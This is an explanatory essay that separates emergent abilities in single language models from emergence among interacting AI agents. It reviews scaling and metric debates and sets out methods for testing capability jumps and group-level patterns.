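# Emergence in populations of AI agents and in single models: how to tell them apart and judge the risk

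## Two meanings of emergence in AI

Emergence occurs when a system of many parts has properties that none of the parts has alone. The idea comes from physics, biology and the study of complex systems. Writers on artificial intelligence use the word in two ways. Some mean behaviour that arises when many automated agents interact, as when trading programs together drive down a price although none was designed to do so. Others mean abilities that appear in a single model once it is large enough. A report of "emergent behaviour" can mean either, and the people who can address one kind often cannot address the other.

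An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts without a human choosing each step. A trading rule a few lines long is an agent, and so is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the function's parameters start as random numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the network produces the desired outputs more often. Programmers write the algorithm, but they don't enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", which a trained model can still reproduce.

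### Wholes and parts

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known statement of the complex-systems sense. Its author, the physicist Philip Anderson, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that this makes chemistry or psychology an application of particle physics. Even when scientists can find the laws that a system's parts obey, they may not be able to work out the whole system from those laws. At each level of complexity, he argued, "entirely new properties appear", and they need research as fundamental as any other. His most striking example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in certain cold materials. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did.

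Anderson also pointed out that three, four or ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape. A large nucleus can be shaped like a football or a plate, but the idea of shape becomes exact only as the number of particles grows without limit. A property of the whole may therefore become better defined as the group grows.

McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, treats this novelty of the whole as the defining mark of emergence. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, although a single gold atom is not. Diamond and graphite are a more useful example because both consist only of carbon atoms. Diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black, and since their parts are the same, the difference must come from how the atoms interact.

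Because novelty alone is easy to claim, complexity scientists usually also require coarse-graining, which means replacing a mass of detail with a few variables that still predict what the system will do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, illustrate this with fluids. Molecular dynamics follows the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without mentioning molecules. The bulk quantities "screen off" the particles, meaning that once the bulk quantities are known, learning more about the particles barely improves the prediction. Stock prices, unemployment and interest rates summarize an economy in a similar way, though less perfectly. A quantity that describes a whole group like this is called a macro variable.

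A flock of birds is the familiar case. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock on a computer without scripting the path of each bird, so he simulated the birds separately and let the motion of the flock come out of the simulation. A computer-science lecture note, the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Boids*, gives the rules that each simulated bird follows:

- Separation: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
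- Alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

Each of the three rules refers only to nearby birds, not to the flock, yet the birds move as a single mass. A complete description of a thousand birds takes 6,000 numbers at each instant, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. For many purposes, the flock's centre, heading, speed and spread are enough, and this shorter description still holds if one bird is removed. If each bird is put in a separate space, the rules no longer apply because no bird has neighbours.

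### Emergent abilities of language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues traced their idea back to Anderson. They adapted the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's definition, that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and narrowed it. They call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Scale, in this literature, means the amount of training computation, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. Wei and colleagues mostly plotted performance against computation.

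Performance typically stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model scales and then climbs well above it. The usual example is three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures from a survey of the field in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers disagree about how much of such jumps comes from the models and how much from the scoring method.

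Another case in Wei and colleagues shows how the surprise comes about. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell apart the senses of a word. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. But the model was too small. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural change they had suggested.

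This meaning of emergence differs from the one that applies to birds and molecules. Anderson's systems gain more parts, and the parts together do something they did not do before. Each point on the curves of Wei and colleagues is a separately trained model, and these models never interact. Scale here means the scale of a single model. The evidence for emergence is also a mismatch between a measurement and a forecast, so it depends partly on the forecasters. With a denser series of models or a better method of extrapolation, an ability could stop counting as emergent even though no model had changed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

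The idea also includes suddenness. CSET points out that the short definition leaves this out, but Wei and colleagues clearly do not mean to count abilities that grow gradually. They use the term "phase transition", which in physics describes changes such as water freezing. Anderson gives them some support, since he wrote that very large systems undergo mathematically sharp transitions. However, he was interested in the state after the transition, which has properties, such as the rigidity of a crystal, that call for new concepts.

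### What a claim of emergence needs

Krakauer and colleagues, who work in complexity science and neuroscience, object to treating a sudden or surprising rise in test scores as emergence. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics is a good compressed theory of a liquid whether or not the liquid ever changed suddenly. A program missing its last control loop may fail every test and then pass them all once someone adds the loop, but there is still no new, simpler way to describe how it works.

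At a minimum, they require higher-level variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to the individual weights. They also list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: adding components produces a new internal organisation, the system passes through a rapid transition to a new organisation, the model uses compressed representations of its own, it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities, and competence from one task carries over to different ones. A rapid transition counts only if the new organisation can be described in new terms.

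Two examples suggest what evidence would satisfy Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and found inside it what looked like a representation of the board. That would be a coarse-grained model of the data, and it did not involve a jump with scale. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because a later study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics and the evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves is weak. They find work by Guth and Ménard on image-type networks more persuasive. As such a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the weights changed from one mathematical form to another when the error peaked between the two falls, so the change in performance coincided with an internal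 reorganisation. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for language models in general provocative but incomplete.

McKenzie agrees with part of this. He writes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty. But his own criterion is much easier to meet. A network that can add would qualify by novelty alone, because no single parameter can add.

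The stricter standard requires evidence from inside the network rather than from test scores, so an evaluator who sees only a model's answers cannot apply it. CSET notes that a sudden ability to find and exploit critical software flaws would be harder to handle than a predictable improvement. This is true whether or not a compressed description exists, so someone concerned with safety may also care about surprise itself. It is clearer to call a sudden rise in ability a capability jump, say whether it falls between model sizes or between successive releases, and leave open whether it is emergent in the physicist's sense.

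Krakauer and colleagues draw a further distinction that matters once language models start to interact. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical components follow simple local rules and produce complex structure. This is the normal case in physics and chemistry. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system adapts or learns, and draws its structure from a complex pre-existing environment. Examples include organisms, brains, economies and language models, whose environment is an enormous body of human text. Emergence is harder to establish in such systems because training adjusts every component individually. If training has in effect programmed the behaviour, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent.

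They put the flocking of real birds under knowledge-in, because evolution shaped the rules each bird follows. The simulated flock, with its three hand-written rules and identical members, is arguably closer to the other end. In a population of language-model agents, each member already has a great deal of knowledge from training, often on much the same text, so a pattern that seems to come from their interaction may have been present in each of them before they interacted.

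### One network or many agents

Emergence in the older sense arguably applies to single models too. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that a neural network is itself a complex system of simple parts. An artificial neuron just adds up weighted signals and passes on a result. The ability to recognise a cat belongs to the network as a whole, not to any neuron or layer, and Havlík concludes that such abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics or biology. CSET says that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the older sense, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

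Havlík supports the argument with evidence that networks are sensitive to tiny changes in their starting weights. In one study he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as drawing all the starting weights again. This is a good reason to expect that predicting the whole from its parts will be hard, but Krakauer and colleagues ask for a few variables that would predict the behaviour of the whole, and the evidence does not supply them. If every ability of every network is emergent, the word also no longer helps identify the cases that anyone needs to worry about. CSET similarly concedes that emergence in general is so common that the term often has limited use.

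Havlík is nevertheless right that a single model has parts and a whole. The two senses of emergence therefore refer to different levels of a system, rather than separating simple systems from complex ones. For an emergent ability, the whole is one model, and the parts, when researchers examine them, are its neurons and weights. For population-level emergence, the parts are complete agents, and the whole is the market, platform or network in which they interact. Both kinds can occur together, as when capable models cooperate, and a single incident may then need an explanation at both levels.

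### Structural and systemic risk

Two further terms describe what can go wrong, and neither means the same as emergence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse too narrow. In an accident, a system behaves in an unintended way. In misuse, a person uses it unethically. Both categories concern the last step before the harm. Structural risk is harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and relations among actors. On a prominent account of the outbreak of war in 1914, which historians still debate, the railways worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

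Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical failure. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. To tell structural causes from others, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one actor had behaved differently. If the cause is structural, it mostly would not have, just as stopping one hiker does little to prevent an avalanche when many others are walking on a steep slope.

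*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a perspective on risks rather than a separate class of them. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk.

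The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments after the crisis that began in 2007. It defines systemic risk as the risk that an impairment of all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services and may do serious damage to the wider economy. A fall in share prices that makes people poorer counts only if it also disrupts a financial service. Each institution manages its own risks and has little reason to consider the costs its failure would impose on others.

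Under the guidance, an institution's importance depends on its size, whether others could take over its services, and how closely it is connected to other institutions. The guidance also covers institutions that are individually small but significant as a group because they get into distress at the same time. Applied beyond finance, systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a connected system and impairs the whole. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for risks it ties to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

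Whether a problem arises in a single model or among many agents also affects who can do something about it. A developer can delay or restrict a model that has gained a dangerous ability. When the problem arises among agents with many different owners, a change by one owner may achieve very little, and whoever sets the rules for how the agents interact has more promising options.

| | Population-level emergence | Emergent ability |
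|---|---|---|
| Unit | A group of interacting agents | One model |
| What is varied | The number of agents, their mix, who meets whom and under what rules | Training computation, parameters and data |
| What counts as evidence | A macro variable that predicts the behaviour of the group, and a pattern that disappears when the agents work alone | An ability that smaller models lack and that extrapolation from them missed; for Krakauer and colleagues, also a new compressed description of the network |
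| Who could act on it | Exchanges, platforms and regulators; owners of agents acting together | The developer that trains and releases the model, and those who regulate it |

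## Testing whether a single model's ability has jumped

The standard example of a sudden ability is still GPT-3's three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A graph of these scores doesn't show how nearly correct answers were scored, whether a second training run would have ended the same way, what else changed along with size, or what anyone had predicted. An evaluator can check these points one at a time, starting with the task and ending with a comparison to a forecast, which someone has to write before anyone tests the new model.

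### Choosing the task

The size at which GPT-3 "learned to add" depends on how many digits the numbers in the test have. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the largest version got every two-digit sum right but did much worse with four or five digits. Wei and colleagues accordingly list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

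That is still true of much stronger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on adding random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with a hundred sums at each length. Most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. Saying that a model can add therefore means little without also saying how many digits the numbers have and whether the model may use tools.

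Researchers also have to choose the task before they see the results. Many claims of emergent abilities rest on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods per task and about 10 model families, which multiply to about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million). Among so many curves, a few will look like sudden jumps by chance, so picking those out afterwards is weak evidence that an ability has jumped.

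### Scoring partial progress

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. A pass/fail scorer accepts only a completely correct answer, so the model passes with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
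|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From 0.80 to 0.99, the chance per token rises by less than a quarter, while the pass rate rises eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps arise in this way. They start from the loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over much text, it falls smoothly as models grow. If N is the number of parameters, a simple version of this scaling law is

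loss(N) = (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, with c positive and α negative.

The chance of getting a token right is then e<sup>−loss</sup>, and the chance of getting n tokens right in a row is about e<sup>−n × loss</sup>. Both rise smoothly as loss falls, but for long answers the pass rate stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

Running this reasoning backwards makes the rise in GPT-3's scores look much less abrupt. If each sum is treated as four independent digits, pass rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. The gain in digit accuracy for each tenfold increase in size is smaller above 13 billion parameters than below. The conversion is rough, since many of the sums have only three digits and GPT-3 does not always process numbers digit by digit. The GPT-3 family also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody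 can tell where in that range the rise took place.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds numbers, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, the share of fully correct answers is higher than p<sup>10</sup>. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, the pass rate would equal p and the scoring would create no bend. Measuring the distortion in a given case therefore requires data, because the formula shows only how large it can be.

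"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. It used GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, instead of pass/fail, the sharp rise became a smooth improvement. The paper also used more test questions, because a short test can miss a weak ability. For example, a model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,024 tries, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

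The same pattern held across BIG-Bench. Two scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in an earlier hand count. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option highest and nothing otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence. As they enlarged a simple network that compresses and reconstructs images, its average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

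Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the usual scores were still close to guessing. They thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

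Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from phonetic script among the tasks where this happens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those measures describe a model's text, not its skill at a task, so the changes are stronger evidence for some kind of reorganisation than for a sudden ability.

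A smooth score can also hide distinct stages. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased. But the smallest models assigned little probability to any president, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two questions.

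Havlík points out that the right score also depends on what the tester means by mastery. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. Reporting both scores is sensible for an evaluator, because the continuous score is better for anticipating an ability and the pass rate is closer to what the model can do in use.

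### Repeating the training run

A scaling curve usually has only one training run at each model size, because runs are expensive. To see what such curves leave out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks at each size using 250 random seeds for a counting task and 200 for an addition task. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In the addition task, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so only a network that had learned a general procedure could do well.

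Every run failed at the smallest sizes. Once the networks were three layers deep, the runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. Widening the networks produced a similar split. As size increased further, the high-scoring group gradually grew to include most of the runs. The most common result therefore jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose much more evenly.

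For example, suppose that a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily with size, from 8% to 24%, 40%, 56% and 72%. A researcher who trains only one model per size doesn't see these averages. More than half the time, they will get zeros at the smaller sizes and 80% at the larger ones, which looks like a threshold. Another researcher using different random seeds may find the threshold at a different size.

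Pass/fail scoring could still have produced the split. To check, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no cut-off. The runs still fell into two clusters, contrary to what one would expect from the mirage argument.

Full training runs of large language models were too expensive to repeat, so Zhao and colleagues took two small models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs still scored near zero, while another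 scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. For the larger model, this was already true at 10%.

The clusters also appeared in the loss on the test questions. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster at the 0.1% level. But the distribution of the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs.

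This is good evidence that a single curve can mislead in either direction, but it covers small models. In the Qwen experiment, the difference between 0% and 25% mostly reflects whether the model follows the answer format. Following a format is a discrete skill, and a jump in it can sharply raise an exam score without a matching gain in knowledge. Replacing the top of an already trained model probably also produces less variety than training from scratch.

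Developers will not train a frontier model 200 times, but they can repeat training runs at small sizes and see whether the results cluster, or reinitialise part of a larger model as Zhao and colleagues did. Drawing many answers from one finished model takes much less compute and should be routine, but it measures only how much that model's answers vary. It cannot show whether another training run would have produced a model without the ability.

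### Plotting ability against training loss

Size is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because developers keep getting better performance from the same number of parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance but GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

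Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted performance against training loss. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets, and also tested the three main models at intervals during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

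On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two collections of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 11%, taking the geometric average. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as

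loss(N) = L<sub>∞</sub> + (N<sub>0</sub>/N)<sup>α</sup>,

where L<sub>∞</sub> is the part that no increase in size can remove, and N<sub>0</sub> and α are positive constants. A threshold η in the loss then becomes a threshold in size, N<sub>0</sub>(η − L<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup>. Better or longer training changes the size at which a model crosses the line, but on this account the line itself stays where it is.

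Du and colleagues also respond to the argument about metrics. On the two examination datasets, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they explain that it can improve before the model is able to answer the questions. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% earns a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), while being certain of a wrong answer earns a 2. A model that starts out confidently wrong can therefore move towards 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and in these experiments the score did not beat 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. A smooth Brier curve may therefore show only that the model is becoming better calibrated. Finding out whether this also explains the LaMDA result would require a similar comparison with guessing.

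The reply is limited in part because Du and colleagues checked continuous measures on the examination questions but not on the word problems. The value 2.2 is also specific to their training text and tokenization, so it cannot be compared directly with losses from models trained on other text. Their curves bend at the threshold rather than jump, and performance "gradually climbs" beyond it. This is evidence that an ability can be absent and then appear, but much weaker evidence that it appears all at once.

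Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the claim that loss determines ability. If training losses across runs are distributed around a single peak but test scores form two clusters, then training loss alone is not enough to tell which cluster a run is in. The conflict may be limited to runs near a threshold, where chance matters most.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a steep pass/fail curve is no evidence of a sudden change in the model until someone has rescored the same answers, though they never claimed that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Du and colleagues are also right that models do no better than guessing on some tasks until training has gone far enough. Zhao and colleagues are right that there are real breaks between individual runs, but their results also mean that no single size separates the models that have an ability from those that don't.

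### Writing down a forecast first

Wei and colleagues' definition depends on what extrapolation would have predicted, so without a written forecast, applying it relies on people's memories of what they expected. A poor forecast can also make a predictable gain look surprising. Suppose the loss per token on a ten-token task is 0.8 for a small model and 0.4 for one ten times larger. By the formula above, their pass rates are 0.03% and 1.8%. A straight line through those pass rates predicts less than 4% after another tenfold increase in size. If each further tenfold increase halves the loss again, the actual pass rates are 13.5% and then 37%. Extrapolating the loss and then converting it to a pass rate would have predicted both.

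In practice, this works less well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Koyejo and others, starts from the observation that researchers can predict the training loss well but often cannot predict particular abilities. One reason, already visible in Du and colleagues' account, is that the training loss averages over every token in every document, while a test depends on the loss for particular answers to particular questions, which may be unlike anything in the training text. In a multiple-choice test, the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

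Zhao and colleagues add that where runs cluster, a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. A single predicted score, such as 40%, could be correct on average but wrong for every actual model. They also cite Snell and colleagues, who trained models directly on a task and found that some then acquired the ability at a smaller scale than usual. A developer could use these small models as an early sign of what a larger model will do without special training.

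A useful forecast specifies the task, the scoring, the tools the model may use and a range of likely results. The forecasting method should also have worked on earlier models. If it has, a result far outside the range is good evidence that the model's ability changed unexpectedly. If the method has never predicted anything correctly, the same result is stronger evidence of a flawed method than of an unexpected change in the model.

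### Reading the 2026 releases

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published it in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*. An April revision of that paper gave the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a score of 0.50%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for the model of that name. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model and passes on its actions. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

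This is clearly a capability jump between successive releases, but it is not a scaling curve in the sense of Wei and colleagues. At best, their curves follow one family of models in which the developer changes the scale and holds most other things constant. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores are plotted by date and come from two companies, and models released months apart can differ in size, training data, training methods and computation per answer. Each score is also the best available at its date, so the series can only rise. A developer could test for emergence by running smaller and larger versions of one model, trained in the same way, through the same harness.

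The two September scores show why the choice of task matters. They differ by 37 percentage points but come from the same release, so improvement in the model can't explain the gap. Comparing March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness. The foundation treats September's 62.7% as the score comparable to March's.

Even the like-for-like rise looks less abrupt when the scores are treated as chances of success and converted into odds. The odds go from about 1 to 199 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, growing roughly threefold per month over both intervals. Three points from different models cannot establish a trend, and an ARC-AGI-3 score is not strictly a success rate, but a rise from almost nothing to nearly two thirds is compatible with a fairly constant pace. That pace was still very fast, and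 only a forecast from before July could show whether anyone should have been surprised.

Broader measures rose much less sharply. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 points in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is close to the recent trend. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later update estimated 14 a year since September 2024. The index began rising faster in 2024, but it shows no jump in 2026 comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3.

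A model's performance on one task can change quickly while its overall performance changes slowly, because any one task involves a tiny part of what the model can produce. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which varies far more than seasonal averages. If an index were a plain average of fifty tasks, a rise of 62 points on one of them would add only about 1.2 points to the total. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but a single benchmark still has a limited effect on the index. Sudden gains on different tasks also come at different times, so together they can look like steady progress.

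A steady index is therefore weak evidence that a particular ability has not jumped. Ganguli and colleagues worry that a harmful ability could appear in a large model after smaller ones had shown no sign of it. An evaluator concerned about one such ability, for example finding flaws in software, has to test every new release for it directly, with the tools that users will have.

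## Testing whether a group of agents does more than its members

To find out whether a pattern comes from interaction among agents, an evaluator has to compare how the same agents behave when they can affect each other and when they can't. Suppose ten purchasing agents order the same component for ten factories. The supplier's price rises with total orders, and each agent sees only the price. After a few weeks, total orders start to swing between very high and very low levels. The fact that nobody designed the agents to do this doesn't alone establish that their interaction is the cause.

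### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator should first name the macro variable, here the total daily order, and the pattern, here swings above a chosen size. As with choosing benchmark tasks, the evaluator has to do this before the results are in.

Each agent should then run alone, in a market where it is the only buyer. If an agent's orders swing when it runs alone, the group isn't needed to explain the swings. This step matters especially for language models, because copies of one model share habits from training.

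The solo runs also provide a null model, which estimates how the macro variable would behave if the agents kept their individual habits but did not influence each other. The simplest null model adds up the orders from ten solo runs. If solo runs are impossible, the evaluator can take each agent's orders from a different run of the group, which preserves how each agent behaves but disrupts the relative timing of their orders.

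Suppose ten agents each place a daily order with variance s². The total has variance 10s² if the orders are independent, and 100s² if the agents all order the same amount each day. The variance of the total divided by the sum of the individual variances therefore measures herding. This ratio is about 1 for independent agents, 10 for identical ones, and below 1 when agents offset each other.

When the ratio is high, the agents may be moving together because they react to each other through the price, or because they all react to outside news such as a report of a shortage. To tell which, the evaluator has to change how the agents interact, for example by making the price follow a history recorded before they arrived, so that their orders can't affect it. If the swings disappear, they depended on the feedback from orders to price. If halving the price's response to orders also shrinks the swings,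 that is further evidence.

### Splitting information among the parts

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or dispute the claims. They propose a stricter criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that no part carries alone.

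Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the result of a fair coin toss. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, have about an outcome Y into four amounts:

I(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>; Y) = redundancy + unique to X<sub>1</sub> + unique to X<sub>2</sub> + synergy.

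Redundancy is information that each part carries by itself, and synergy is information available only from both together. The information in X<sub>1</sub> alone is the redundancy plus what is unique to X<sub>1</sub>, and likewise for X<sub>2</sub>. With the equation for the total, that makes three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the amounts separately. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the information in X<sub>1</sub> or in X<sub>2</sub>, whichever is smaller.

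The choice of measure affects the result. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two sensors are both on, and each sensor is on half the time, independently of the other. Together the sensors give 0.81 bits of information about the alarm, and each alone gives 0.31. The common measure yields 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through another definition, which counts only what someone could disclose about the pair without revealing anything about either sensor, and it gives 0.31 bits of synergy. They recommend naming the measure and checking the result with a second one.

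The number of terms also grows so fast that the full calculation is impractical for six or more parts. For larger groups, Riedl and Rosas describe a practical score. If V is the macro variable, X<sub>k</sub> is the state of agent k, and ℓ is a chosen interval of time,

score = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+ℓ</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+ℓ</sub>).

The first term is the information that the macro variable's present value gives about its own future. The sum adds the information that each agent's present state gives about that same future. A positive score means that the macro variable gives more information about its future than the combined total from the agents taken separately.

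### Complementary agents and identical agents

Suppose two agents each hold a bit, 0 or 1, and the macro variable is whether the bits differ, which they do in half of all runs. At every step both agents draw new random bits, but whether the bits differ stays the same throughout a run. The macro variable's current value therefore gives 1 bit of information about its next value. Either agent's current bit alone gives 0 bits of information about that next value, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

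Now suppose n agents all hold the same bit, chosen at random at the start of a run and then kept. The macro variable is this shared bit. It again gives 1 bit of information about its own future, but each agent also gives 1 bit about that same future, so the score is 1 − n. For ten agents, the score is −9.

The score is therefore built to find complementary roles, and it is negative for herding. By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, pure herding is not emergence, even if the agents reached it by copying each other. Yet herding may be more dangerous. If ten trading programs sell at once, the price falls whether or not their roles are complementary. Riedl and Rosas also point out that synergy is fragile and redundancy is robust. In the first example, removing one agent destroys the pattern. In the second, removing one of ten changes nothing, so shutting down a single agent would not stop a harmful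 pattern of that kind.

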